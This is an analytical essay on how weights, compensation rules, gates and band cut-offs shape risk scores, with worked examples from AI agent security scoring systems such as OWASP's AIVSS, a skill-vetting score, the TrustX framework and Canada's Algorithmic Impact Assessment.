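People tend to adjust weights too little when ranges change. In 1978, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had college students weight the attributes of apartments and of possible sites for liquefied natural gas plants. Changing the alternatives, and with them the ranges, had a negligible effect on the weights. The researchers thought the students already had plausible ranges in mind and saw no reason to abandon them for a rather artificial change. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber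 found some adjustment, but less than the theory requires.

Monat collects these experiments and compares some of them on an index where 1 means people changed their weights by exactly the right amount and 0 means they did not change them. Von Nitzsch and Weber's subjects averaged 0.34. In a 1995 experiment by Fischer, asking directly about importance gave 0.12, swing weighting gave 0.62, and explicit trade-offs between amounts gave 0.63 to 0.78. Swing weighting is much better than asking about importance, but 0.62 may not be enough. Monat also lists the car buyer's weights at that level of adjustment, and with them the Cavalier still scores higher than the Accord, 5.07 to 4.94.

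Monat concludes that analysts should instead fit the scales to people, by setting the endpoints at the best and worst values the decision maker can imagine. Ordinary importance weights would then be adequate. For AI assessments, such a scale would have the advantage of staying the same as new systems came along. But the method works only if the endpoints on the form match those the rater has in mind, as they probably do for car prices. Two committee members asked for the worst thing an AI agent could do may think of losses that differ a thousandfold, and their weights would not reveal the difference. With swing weighting, they would at least look at the same written endpoints.

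### Multipliers that cancel

In a product, weights of the ordinary kind have no effect on the ranking at all. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, discusses a US Army matrix with five levels of likelihood and four of severity. In Wall's account, the Army multiplies the likelihood level by 0.4 and the severity level by 0.6, and then multiplies the results together. But

0.4L × 0.6S = 0.24LS

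and multiplying every score by 0.24 leaves the hazards in the same order. Swapping the two weights would give identical scores, and so would weights of 24 and 0.01.

The figures in the matrix show that the Army did not use Wall's formula. The cell for an almost certain catastrophe contains 4.4, which is the weighted sum 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4, whereas Wall's formula would give 4.8. The other cells also fit a weighted sum. The choice of formula matters because the two can rank the same three hazards in opposite orders.

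| Hazard | L | S | 0.4L + 0.6S | 0.24LS | L^0.4 × S^0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never, catastrophic | 1 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| Almost certain, negligible | 5 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Likely, marginal | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.44 | 2.35 |

In the last column, the weights are exponents and do affect the ranking. A designer who uses them as multipliers instead in effect gives both criteria the same exponent, 1, even if the designer documents severity as more important. Multipliers change every score by the same proportion, though they can still move a hazard into another band if the cut-offs don't change.

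### Stated and effective weights

A weight can be correct as a rate of exchange between criteria and still have little influence on which systems rank as riskiest. If all of a company's chatbots handle the same customer records, they get the same rating for data sensitivity, and that criterion cannot distinguish them even with a weight of 0.9.

When the criteria are uncorrelated, the share of the variation in the totals that comes from criterion i is

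wᵢ²σᵢ² / (w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … + wₙ²σₙ²)

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings differ from one system to the next. Suppose severity has a weight of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while likelihood has a weight of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Severity then accounts for 12% of the variation in the totals, and likelihood for 88%.

Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If publications have seven times the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of each of the others, they account for 78% of the variation in the index. Teaching and administration account for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for each of these, but the three shares have to add up to 100%.)

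The dean could standardise the ratings, which means rescaling them so that each criterion varies equally, but correlations between the criteria would still tie some of them more closely to the index than others. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each has a squared correlation of 0.66 with the index, against 0.23 for publications. Good teachers also tend to score well on administration, so they gain points on both criteria.

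Real indices show similar gaps. Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, measured each component's influence by how much the variance of the index would fall, on average, if that component were fixed. They then rescaled the results to sum to 1 so they could be compared with the stated weights.

| Index | Component | Stated weight | Measured influence |
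|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Governance Index | Reporting practices | 0.40 | 0.303 |
| Resource Governance Index | Safeguards and quality controls | 0.20 | 0.276 |
| Good Country Index | Culture | 0.143 | 0.235 |
| Good Country Index | International peace and security | 0.143 | 0.017 |
| Water Retention Index | Slope | 0.20 | 0.313 |
| Water Retention Index | Percolation to groundwater | 0.20 | 0.096 |

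Changing the weights does not always give each criterion its intended influence. The designers of the Resource Governance Index intended reporting practices to have twice the influence of the other components. Becker and colleagues could achieve this only with a weight of 1.30 on reporting and −0.46 on safeguards, which means a country would lose points for having better safeguards. When two criteria are strongly correlated, no sensible choice of weights can make one much more influential than the other.

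Paruolo and colleagues call the mismatch a paradox, which it is if a weight is read as a share of influence, but much less so if it is read as a rate of exchange. If a company's systems hardly differ in data sensitivity, data sensitivity should not decide which is riskiest. Deployment decisions also tend to compare one system's total with a cut-off, and a criterion on which every system scores highly still raises every total. Effective weights are more useful as a check on the raters. A risk team that believes severity drives its scores, but finds that likelihood accounts for 88% of the variation, should check whether its systems really are alike in severity or whether raters have been giving every system a 3 for it.

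### OWASP's score for AI agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) rates security flaws in AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools with some independence. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on March 19, 2026, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

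The assessor starts with the flaw's score under CVSS, the security industry's standard rating of software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The next step is to rate the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on ten factors. These are its autonomy, tools, natural language interface, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, ability to change identity, links with other agents, and ability to modify itself. If B is the CVSS score and F is the sum of the ten ratings, OWASP calculates

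uplift = (10 − B) × (F/10) × T

score = (B + uplift) × M

T is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1.00 if mitigation is weak or absent, 0.83 if it is partial, and 0.67 if it is strong.

All ten factors have the same weight, so letting ordinary language drive an agent's tools adds as much to F as letting the agent act in production without human approval. OWASP lists the factors that matter most for each type of risk (for tool misuse, for example, they are autonomy, tools and language), but the formula does not use this list.

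A factor adds fewer points when the flaw's CVSS score, B, is higher. With T at its default of 0.97 and no mitigation, raising one factor from 0 to 1 adds 0.097 × (10 − B) points, which is 0.77 points for a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 and 0.06 points for a flaw with a score of 9.4. This happens because the formula uses the factors to fill the gap between B and 10, which keeps the score from exceeding 10.

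OWASP works through one scenario for each of ten risks, using the default values of T and M. In December 2025, it also asked contributors to rank the risks by severity.

| Risk | CVSS score | Sum of factors | Final score | Contributors' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | Upper middle |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | Upper middle |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | Middle |
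| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | Highest |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | Middle |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | Low |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | Near the top |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | Upper middle |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | Low |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | Near the top |

The agent factors barely change the CVSS order in OWASP's own ten examples, although OWASP warns users that they can "significantly reshuffle" it. They separate the two flaws that tie at 9.4 and lift cascading failures above identity impersonation. The final score has a squared correlation of 0.97 with the CVSS score and 0.45 with the sum of the factors. Most of the effective weight falls on CVSS because its scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, while the sums run only from 6.5 to 9.5. The factors would have more effect in a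 set of examples that included some simpler agents.

The contributors disagree with the scores most about goal manipulation, which they place near the top even though it has the lowest of the ten scores. This is weak evidence against the formula, because each score is for a single scenario, while the contributors judged whole categories. The survey cannot supply weights for the ten factors either, because it covered risks rather than factors. OWASP treats the survey as an outside check.

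M makes the biggest difference. The highest possible score with strong mitigation is 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, which OWASP's bands label medium, so no strongly mitigated flaw can rate as high or critical. But OWASP explains the 0.67 as a floor that reflects the risk remaining after even the best mitigation. It calls the number a "provisional anchor" that the designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work.

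### Votes and incidents

OWASP also publishes a Top 10 of security risks for applications built on large language models. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes, but for the edition released on August 3 (OWASP, 2026), the project also used records of real incidents. According to the software security company ReversingLabs, it gathered 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The project gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter. Its leaders reasoned that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data should not overturn it. They said that a quarter of the weight is enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the incident data differ widely.

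*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, describes two risks that ranked very differently in a vote of practitioners and in the incident record. Practitioners put prompt injection first, though it would have missed the top ten on the incident record alone. (In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.) Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. In the final list, prompt injection stayed first and misinformation rose from ninth to seventh.

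An example with invented ranks shows how much the split between the vote and the incident data affects the result. If prompt injection ranked 1st in the vote and 11th in the data, and misinformation ranked 9th and 2nd, averaging the ranks with 75% of the weight on the vote would give prompt injection 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5 and misinformation 7.25, where lower means more serious. The incident data would need more than 47% of the weight to reverse the order. If the project averaged vote shares and incident counts instead, the influence of each would depend on how widely its figures varied, so a 25% weight might give the incident data much more or less than a quarter of the influence.

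The 75/25 split weights two sources of evidence, whereas the weights discussed so far compare harms. In the simplest case, where two estimates of the same quantity are unbiased and have independent errors, the most accurate average weights each in inverse proportion to its error variance. The 75/25 split would then be right if the incident record had three times the error variance of the vote. One year of data is noisy, which is a reason to give it less weight, but knowing that isn't enough to set the weight at 25%.

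Bias in the incident data is a harder problem than noise. Invicti attributes the low count for prompt injection to defenders' efforts, which keep successful attacks out of public databases. That may well be true, but the count would also be low if prompt injection were less dangerous. If defence does hide prompt injection incidents, the natural remedy is to correct that count. Giving all the incident data a low weight also discounts the evidence about misinformation, a risk that practitioners may be underrating.

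### The case for equal weights

A designer who cannot defend any particular set of weights may use equal ones, and there is evidence to support this choice. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed research that compared expert intuition with weighted sums. Sums with statistically optimal weights predicted outcomes such as students' grades better than the experts did, and so did sums with equal weights, which Dawes called "quite robust" for this purpose. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) retells one of the cruder examples, which predicts whether a couple is happy by comparing how often they have sex with how often they argue. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued.

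*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* helps to explain the result. For standardised predictors that are uncorrelated, the accuracy lost by using the wrong weights equals the sum of the squared errors in the weights. Suppose the best weights are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and a designer uses 0.5 for all three. The best weights explain 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.16, or 77%, of the variance in the outcome. The designer's weights lose 0.01 + 0 + 0.01, or 2 percentage points, and still explain 75%.

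Equal weights are even safer when the criteria are positively correlated, and riskier when they are negatively correlated. We can see this with two standardised criteria by comparing totals that use weights of 0.7 and 0.3 with totals that use 0.5 and 0.5.

| Correlation between the criteria | Correlation between the two sets of totals |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.93 |
| −0.7 | 0.72 |

The choice of weights hardly matters in the top row because the criteria rise and fall together, which is also why Becker and colleagues could not separate the influence of correlated criteria. The weights matter a lot in the bottom row, which is closer to a list of hazards where the severe ones are the rare ones.

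*Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes Daniel Kahneman's summary of Dawes, which includes two conditions. Each predictor must have some validity, and the predictors' values must be comparable, for instance through standardisation. Criteria for AI risk do not always meet even the first condition. The Canadian payroll assistant gained points for relieving staff of dull work, which moved its score in the wrong direction. Equal weights on scales with arbitrary ranges also repeat the hospital's problem, because they imply $10 million per death on one form and $10,000 on another.

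Dawes's result also depends on having an outcome to predict. Researchers could check a formula for predicting grades against the grades students later got. Checking an AI risk score the same way would require records of the harm that scored systems later caused, and for rare disasters those records would be mostly zeros. A formula could do well on such a check by ranking everyday failures correctly while missing the one criterion that matters for a catastrophe.

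Predictive accuracy cannot settle the value judgments in a weight either. A regression on past leaks would not show how many dollars of loss should count as equal to one leaked medical file, because that depends on what people care about. Dawes recommended equal weights for a choice that involves values, which bullet the Denver police should use. The argument for equal weights in such a case has to be that they are simple, open and hard to manipulate, because no later outcome could prove them accurate.

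OWASP's ten agent factors meet these standards fairly well. They share a scale from 0 to 1, and each plausibly makes a flaw more dangerous, so equal weights are a sensible place to start. Dawes's evidence supports equal weights, but it doesn't support the 0.67 or the 0.97, which are specific numbers that somebody chose. OWASP wants reports from organisations to recalibrate the 0.67, and these could also show whether a natural language interface should have as much weight as autonomy.

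## How a low score on one criterion offsets a high score on another

A weighted sum treats a given amount of one harm as equal to some amount of another, so a system's terrible rating on one criterion can be offset by harmless ratings on the rest. Decision analysts call this compensation.

Some rules allow more compensation than others. In *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026), da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues sort them by how much criterion k has to improve to make up for a one-unit worsening of criterion j, with the total S unchanged:

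rate = (∂S/∂xⱼ) ÷ (∂S/∂xₖ)

The trade-off rate between criteria j and k is how much k must improve to offset each point lost on j. For small changes, it equals (∂S/∂xⱼ)/(∂S/∂xₖ), where S is the total score and each ∂ term is the change in S per unit change in one criterion. In a weighted sum, the rate is wⱼ/wₖ, the ratio of the two weights, at every score level, which makes the rule fully compensatory. Under a partially compensatory rule, the rate rises as criterion j gets worse. Under a non-compensatory rule, improving the other criteria cannot raise the total above the limit set by the worst one.

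### What a weighted sum assumes

With a constant rate, two criteria offset each other in the same proportion whatever the ratings on the others. In the insurer's score, data sensitivity has a weight of 0.3 and freedom from human checks has a weight of 0.2. Lowering data sensitivity by one level therefore offsets an increase of one and a half levels in freedom from human checks, whether a wrong letter would cause mild annoyance or ruin someone.

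A weighted sum also assumes that any harm can be offset. This is more reasonable than it sounds, since people accept a small chance of death for the benefits of driving, and anyone who refused all such trades could deploy nothing. But on a risk form, a high rating is usually offset only by the absence of some other harm, not by a benefit. If an AI agent permanently deletes a hospital's appointment records, the loss is no less serious because the records weren't confidential.

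Both assumptions are reasonable when the criteria measure separate losses in the same unit. A system that costs $1 million in refunds and $2 million in fines costs $3 million in total, and a saving on refunds offsets an equal increase in fines. The assumptions are much less reasonable when the criteria describe different aspects of the same harm, such as how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it.

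### The Skill Agentic Risk Score

AI agents can install "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that other people publish. OpenClaw, an open platform for agents, hosts more than 60,000 of them, and one attack campaign put 1,184 malicious skills into its marketplace. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, propose a score for vetting them. A language model rates each skill from 0 to 3 on five criteria:

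score = (2F + 1.5D + 1.5I + 2B + 2C) / 2.7

F is how easily someone can hijack the skill's instructions, D is how sensitive its data is, I is how irreversible its actions are, B is how far the harm spreads (the blast radius), and C is how much more dangerous the skill becomes when combined with others. Dividing by 2.7 gives a scale from 0 to 10. Skills scoring up to 3.9 count as benign, those from 4.0 to 6.9 as suspicious, and those at 7.0 or more as malicious.

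Three hypothetical skills show how a low score on one criterion can offset a high score on another. The first runs a fixed script to delete a public database that other organisations rely on. Its data are public, nobody can alter its instructions, and combining it with other skills adds nothing.

| Skill | F | D | I | B | C | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a public database | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3.89 | Benign |
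| Edits a team's documents, with undo | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.07 | Suspicious |
| Middling on everything | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6.67 | Suspicious |

The database skill has the highest possible ratings for both irreversibility and blast radius, and the formula makes it 10.5/2.7 = 3.89, or benign. The document editor scores higher. The labels have consequences, because Hossain and colleagues run a skill in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, only if this first stage finds it suspicious or worse. (An independent scanner must also have flagged it.)

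A small change in one weight changes the label. If irreversibility had a weight of 2 instead of 1.5, the maximum would rise from 27 to 28.5 and the divisor from 2.7 to 2.85. The database skill would then score 12/2.85 = 4.21 and count as suspicious. With equal weights, it would score exactly 4.0 and also count as suspicious.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) defend their weights in *SkillVetBench*, a companion paper on their public leaderboard. They call the weights "a design choice" and report that rankings barely depend on them, because the five ratings tend to rise together in malicious skills. The average skill that plants false memories in an agent scores 6.65 with the published weights and 6.59 with equal ones. A real skill that controls a Windows desktop scores 8.0 either way. Across 78 confirmed malicious skills, every category of attack averaged at least 2.0 for F and 1.8 for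 C, so the database skill resembles none of those averages. But averaging hides the lopsided profiles for which the weights matter, so these checks leave them untested.

The reason Hossain and colleagues give for the lower weights is also a reason not to add the scores. They give data sensitivity and irreversibility a weight of 1.5 because these criteria "amplify the impact of any exploit" without being a way to attack. A factor that amplifies impact should multiply it, but the formula adds 1.67 points for full irreversibility whether the harm reaches one user or thousands.

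The leaderboard also publishes a CVSS rating for each skill. Hossain and colleagues refuse to merge it with their own score because "a fused score would hide exactly the divergences that carry the most signal." The same argument applies to combining the five ratings that make up their own score.

### Full marks for impact in Canada's tool

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is also a weighted sum, so low scores in other areas can offset a high score for Impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat assigns 52 of the 169 risk points to the Impact area. A system that scored all 52 and no others would get 31%, which is Level II ("moderate impact"), even though its effects could match the written description of Level IV.

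This is an arithmetical bound, and no real filing matches it. A system with such grave effects on people would almost certainly use personal information and so score points for Data, and its line of business might add more. It would still need about 35 points from the other areas to reach Level III, the lowest level at which the 2023 directive required a human to make the final decision.

Compensation also means that a low score on one criterion can limit the total. A system with no Data points can score at most 114 points, or 67%, which is Level III, so it cannot reach Level IV however badly it might hurt people.

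### The geometric mean

Designers who want to limit compensation often replace the sum with a geometric mean, G, a weighted product whose exponents add up to 1.

*VAHBench* (2026), a test of AI video generation, gives an example with three equally weighted quality scores. The sets 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 1, 0.75, 0.05 both have an ordinary average of 0.6, but their geometric means are 0.600 and 0.335. The second is lower because a score near zero, such as 0.05, reduces a geometric mean much more than an ordinary average.

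The geometric mean penalises a low score on one criterion, which is useful when high scores are good. On a risk scale, high ratings are bad, so a low rating on one criterion hides a high rating on another. Ratings of 3 and 3 give 3, while ratings of 5 and 1 give only 2.24. The database skill would score 0 because it has a 0 on three criteria. For the geometric mean to penalise a severe risk, an assessor has to convert the risk ratings into safety ratings before multiplying.

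The choice of direction is also a claim about how harm happens. Multiplying risks treats every factor as necessary for harm, while multiplying safety ratings treats a failure on any one as serious. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which gathers evidence on AI models for the EU's Code of Practice, combines a safety score s with a capability score c:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

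Users choose the weight w. When w is 0.5, a very capable and very safe model (c = 90, s = 90) and a fairly capable but quite unsafe one (c = 70, s = 30) both score 30. If harm needs both the ability and the tendency to cause it, the natural measure is c × (100 − s), which gives 900 for the first model and 4,900 for the second.

Even on the right kind of scale, a geometric mean lets high scores offset much of a low one. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) uses a geometric mean in the ProofAgent Index, a commercial developer's measure of whether an agent is ready for use. The index combines four scores out of 100, for behaviour, context, compliance and governance. An agent with 30 for governance and 95 on the other three would get 71, compared with 79 under an ordinary average.

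In a geometric mean, only a score of zero acts as a veto, because it makes the total zero. Software usually replaces zeros with a tiny positive number so that it can take logarithms. If the other three scores are perfect, replacing the zero with 1 makes the total 32, and replacing it with 0.01 makes it 10. Bousetouane doesn't rely on the mean as a veto: "Critical deficiencies are not handled by the geometric mean."

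### Taking the highest rating

The simplest way to stop compensation is to let the worst rating decide:

R = max(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

The ordinary average and the maximum are two ends of a range. Between them lie the power means, for which da Silva Vieira and colleagues give the general formula. With weights that add up to 1, it is

M = (w₁r₁^p + w₂r₂^p + … + wₙrₙ^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the weighted average. On a risk scale, raising p gives the highest ratings more influence, and the result approaches the single highest rating. The next table applies four rules to the three skills and converts each result to a scale from 0 to 10. For the geometric mean, we convert each rating r to a safety fraction, (3 − r)/3, take the geometric mean G of those fractions, and report 10 × (1 − G).

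| Skill | Weighted average | Geometric mean of safety | Power mean, p = 4 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a public database | 3.9 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| Edits a team's documents, with undo | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Middling on everything | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

When p is above about 2.3, the power mean ranks the database skill first while still counting the other ratings. Below that, the middling skill ranks higher. The weakness of this method is that someone has to choose p, and no obvious fact about deleted databases determines whether it should be 2 or 4.

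*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and data sensitivity, and classifies each agent by its highest rating. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, as does full autonomy. A system made of several agents inherits the highest tier among them. In the paper's example, a decision support system averages only 1.42, but a 3 for regulated data places it in the top tier.

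Under the published rules, the average that Liu and colleagues also calculate never determines whether a score falls in the low or medium tier, although they say it separates the two. The low tier requires a 1 on all twelve dimensions, so its average is always exactly 1. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one rating of 2 or higher, which already rules out the low tier.

Even if one step of a calculation keeps only the worst score, a later step can average it with better ones. The Code of Practice pipeline has a "worst-case" setting that keeps a model's lowest safety score on each test item but then averages those scores across the items, so good scores on many items can still offset a disastrous score on one.

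### Gates before scores

A gate is a rule that one sufficiently bad rating decides the outcome, whatever the other ratings are. Unlike taking the maximum of all the ratings, a gate can apply to a few chosen criteria while a score combines the rest.

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proves that such a rule is necessary if the other criteria must never outweigh one critical criterion. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. System A scores 0 on the critical criterion and 1 on everything else, so its weighted average is 1 − w, where w is the critical criterion's weight. System B scores b on every criterion. Whenever b is above 0 but below 1 − w, A beats B overall despite scoring lower on the critical criterion. With ten equally weighted criteria, for example, A averages 0.90 and beats a system that scores 0.85 on all ten.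 Changing the weights can make such cases rarer but can't eliminate them unless w is 1.

Lonkar therefore proposes that a system pass only if

S ≥ τ, and U_g ≤ η_g for every gate g

S is the composite score and τ is the minimum it must reach. For each kind of critical error, such as a wrong amount or a missing minus sign, U_g is the error rate and η_g is the highest rate the organisation will tolerate. U_g should be a cautious upper estimate, because finding no errors in testing doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Lonkar writes that the composite score still "may rank systems after feasibility has been established". The proposal is theoretical and has not been tested in a trial.

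Setting a maximum rate of grave errors as the gate answers the objection about driving, because it allows some risk. A gate that allowed no chance of a grave error would forbid everything. The organisation still trades risk against benefit when it chooses the maximum rate, but it does so once, openly, and before it sees any results.

Other recent instruments combine a weighted score with minimum requirements. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) recommends, for high-stakes regulated work, a weighted average of at least 4.0 out of 5 and no score below 3 on any of seven dimensions. With equal weights, a system that scores 5 on six dimensions and 2 on the seventh averages 4.57 but still fails. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) counts policy compliance in its weighted score and also makes it a gate, so software that violates a policy cannot pass.

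In the ProofAgent Index, a prohibited use or a critical safety failure caps an agent's total just below the score required for release. Missing evidence on a required dimension also blocks release. Canada's rule treats missing information the opposite way, giving unknown answers to risk questions the lowest risk score.

### Strict priority by severity

Under strict priority, the assessor compares the most severe problems first and looks at lesser ones only to break ties. Hossain and colleagues use a similar rule to choose a skill's main attack category. They pick the category with the most severe finding and break ties by the number of findings. The Windows desktop skill has three critical findings, three high and one medium, so the critical findings determine its main category.

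A weighted sum can imitate this rule if its weights are far enough apart. When no skill has more than N findings,

S = (N + 1)³ × critical + (N + 1)² × high + (N + 1) × medium + low

ranks skills in strict order of severity. The most findings that any of the language models reported for one skill was 24, which gives weights of 15,625, 625, 25 and 1. One critical finding then scores 15,625, while 24 high ones score 15,000. Weighted sums therefore don't have to allow compensation in practice, but preventing it takes weights as far apart as these.

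A drawback of strict priority is that one doubtful critical finding outranks two dozen well-established findings rated high. Some non-compensatory rules also fail to protect against disaster. For example, some methods rank one option as worse than another if it does worse on more criteria, regardless of how much worse. As da Silva Vieira and colleagues point out, an option with a very bad result on one criterion can still win most of these comparisons.

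### Objections to non-compensatory rules

Using only the maximum rating ignores how moderate risks add up. Under the TrustX rules, an agent with a 2 on all twelve dimensions gets the same tier as a code-completion tool with two 2s and ten 1s. Yet twelve moderate weaknesses can be worse than one severe one, particularly if a single incident can involve several of them. This is less of a problem for a gate followed by a score, because the score still counts the moderate ratings. The TrustX average could also account for moderate ratings if a high enough average moved an agent up to the top tier.

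A designer can also keep the weighted sum and report how unevenly the risk is spread. *AURA* (2025), a framework for assessing agents, reports a variance alongside its weighted total. A low total with a high variance shows that one or two problems dominate. On the five skill ratings, with the published weights, the database skill and the document editor have nearly equal totals, but their variances are 2.14 and 0.17. A high variance is a good warning, but it changes nothing unless it triggers some action of its own.

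Maximum rules, which classify a system by its highest rating on any criterion, also tend to put many systems in the top band. In the seven TrustX examples, only 11 of the 84 ratings are 3s, but they place four of the seven agents in the top tier, and no agent is in the lowest. If each of twelve criteria independently had a 10% chance of a top rating, 72% of systems would land in the top band. Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that this discourages useful products, and mention the transcription tools that Britain's National Health Service adopted despite their high-risk features. They reply that "no amount of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk property", and that early warnings let developers add safeguards.

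This is a fair reason to flag every severe property, but it doesn't show that every flag should trigger the same controls. Top-tier controls include outside validation, continuous monitoring and possibly board approval, and an organisation that requires them for most of its agents may carry them out badly. Fewer gates would help. With gates only on irreversibility and blast radius, the same 10% chance per gate would put 19% of systems in the top band. The TrustX rules instead treat long-term memory as seriously as irreversible harm.

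A more practical objection to a gate is that when one rating decides the outcome, a team has a strong reason to understate it. In the TrustX decision support example, lowering data sensitivity from 3 to 2 would reduce the average only from 1.42 to 1.33 but would take the system out of the top tier. The objection rests more on incentives than on documented cases, and a weighted sum also gives teams a reason to understate ratings. A team whose total is just above a cut-off can lower whichever rating is hardest to check by one level. With a gate, reviewers at least know which rating to check, and designers can tie the gate to a fact, such as whether the agent has access to regulated data.

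An honest scoring mistake can also change an agent's tier. Under the TrustX rubric, an agent with authority to execute transactions scores 3, and one that only reads or advises scores 1. In the worked examples, a commerce agent that makes purchases and payments gets a 1 and lands in the middle tier. Correcting that score to 3 would raise the agent's average only from 1.25 to 1.42, but it would move the agent to the top tier.

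## Where band cut-offs are set and what they conceal

Correcting one rating moves the commerce agent up a tier, which matters because the organisation acts on the tier, not on the ratings behind it. A small difference in score that crosses a cut-off can therefore matter more than a large difference within a band. In Canada's tool, projects at 26% and 50% are both Level II and have the same duties, although the second score is almost twice the first. A project at 51% is Level III and has stricter duties.

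According to Krisper, designers often choose cut-offs arbitrarily, mainly to keep them simple. In the car safety standard ISO 26262, every sum of ranks up to 6 falls in the lowest class, and each sum from 7 to 10 has its own class. Engineers can easily tell which class they are heading for while they are still choosing the ratings, which is convenient for them but also for anyone who wants to stay under a limit.

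### Cox's conditions for colouring a matrix

Cox worked out where the bands in a risk matrix must go for the labels to agree with expected loss. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post from 2009, gives the argument step by step. Likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and a hazard's risk is their product. Cells with the lowest label are green, those with the highest are red, and the rest are yellow. Cox proposed three conditions.

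Weak consistency means that every hazard in a red cell has a higher risk than every hazard in a green cell. This is a modest requirement, since a yellow hazard may still be riskier than a red one.

Betweenness means that a hazard whose likelihood and severity rise together must pass through yellow on its way from green to red. No 2×2 matrix can satisfy this because its green and red cells touch at the centre, so a tiny increase in both likelihood and severity can take a hazard from the lowest label to the highest.

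Consistent colouring means that equal risks get the same colour as far as the grid allows. They can't always match, because hazards of equal risk lie along a curve while cell edges are horizontal and vertical. Cox therefore applied the condition only to the extreme colours, red and green. A cell is red if some of its risks are as high as those in other red cells and none are as low as those in a green cell. A cell is green if some of its risks are as low as those in other green cells and none are as high as those in a red cell. Yellow is for cells that lie between red and green cells or whose risks overlap with both.

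Weak consistency alone prevents a red cell from sharing an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell covers severities from 0.5 to 0.75, the red cell next to it covers 0.75 to 1, and both cover likelihoods from 0.25 to 0.5. A hazard with severity 0.7 and likelihood 0.45 is green but has a risk of 0.315, while a hazard with severity 0.8 and likelihood 0.3 is red but has a risk of only 0.24. This reversal occurs along any shared edge, because the curve of equal risk through the edge's midpoint always leaves part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below.

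The lowest-likelihood row cannot contain a red cell either, however severe the harm. That row starts at a likelihood of zero, so each of its cells includes hazards with almost no risk. A harm of severity 0.95 with a likelihood of 0.001 has a risk of 0.00095, while the green cell in the bottom left corner includes hazards with a risk of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The lowest-severity column cannot contain a red cell for the same reason.

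With the other two conditions added, the bottom row and the left column have to be green throughout, and the row and column next to them cannot contain any red. A 3×3 matrix with three colours then has only one permitted colouring, with a single red cell in the top right corner. A 4×4 matrix also has only one, with four red cells in that corner. A 5×5 matrix has two, and Krisper reproduces this one:

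| Likelihood ↓ / Severity → | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1 | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.6–0.8 | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| 0.4–0.6 | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0.2–0.4 | Green | Green | Green | Green | Green |
| 0–0.2 | Green | Green | Green | Green | Green |

The three red cells are the same ones that score 20 or more, and so count as extreme, in the 5×5 product matrix that the insurer might use. But in that matrix a rare catastrophe is a medium risk and an unlikely one is a high risk, whereas here both are green. If the top of the severity scale is a loss of $10 million, even a 39% chance of losing nearly that much is green. So if a designer follows Cox's conditions on these axes, the colours agree with expected loss at the extremes, but the green band spans expected losses from zero to $4 million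 a year.

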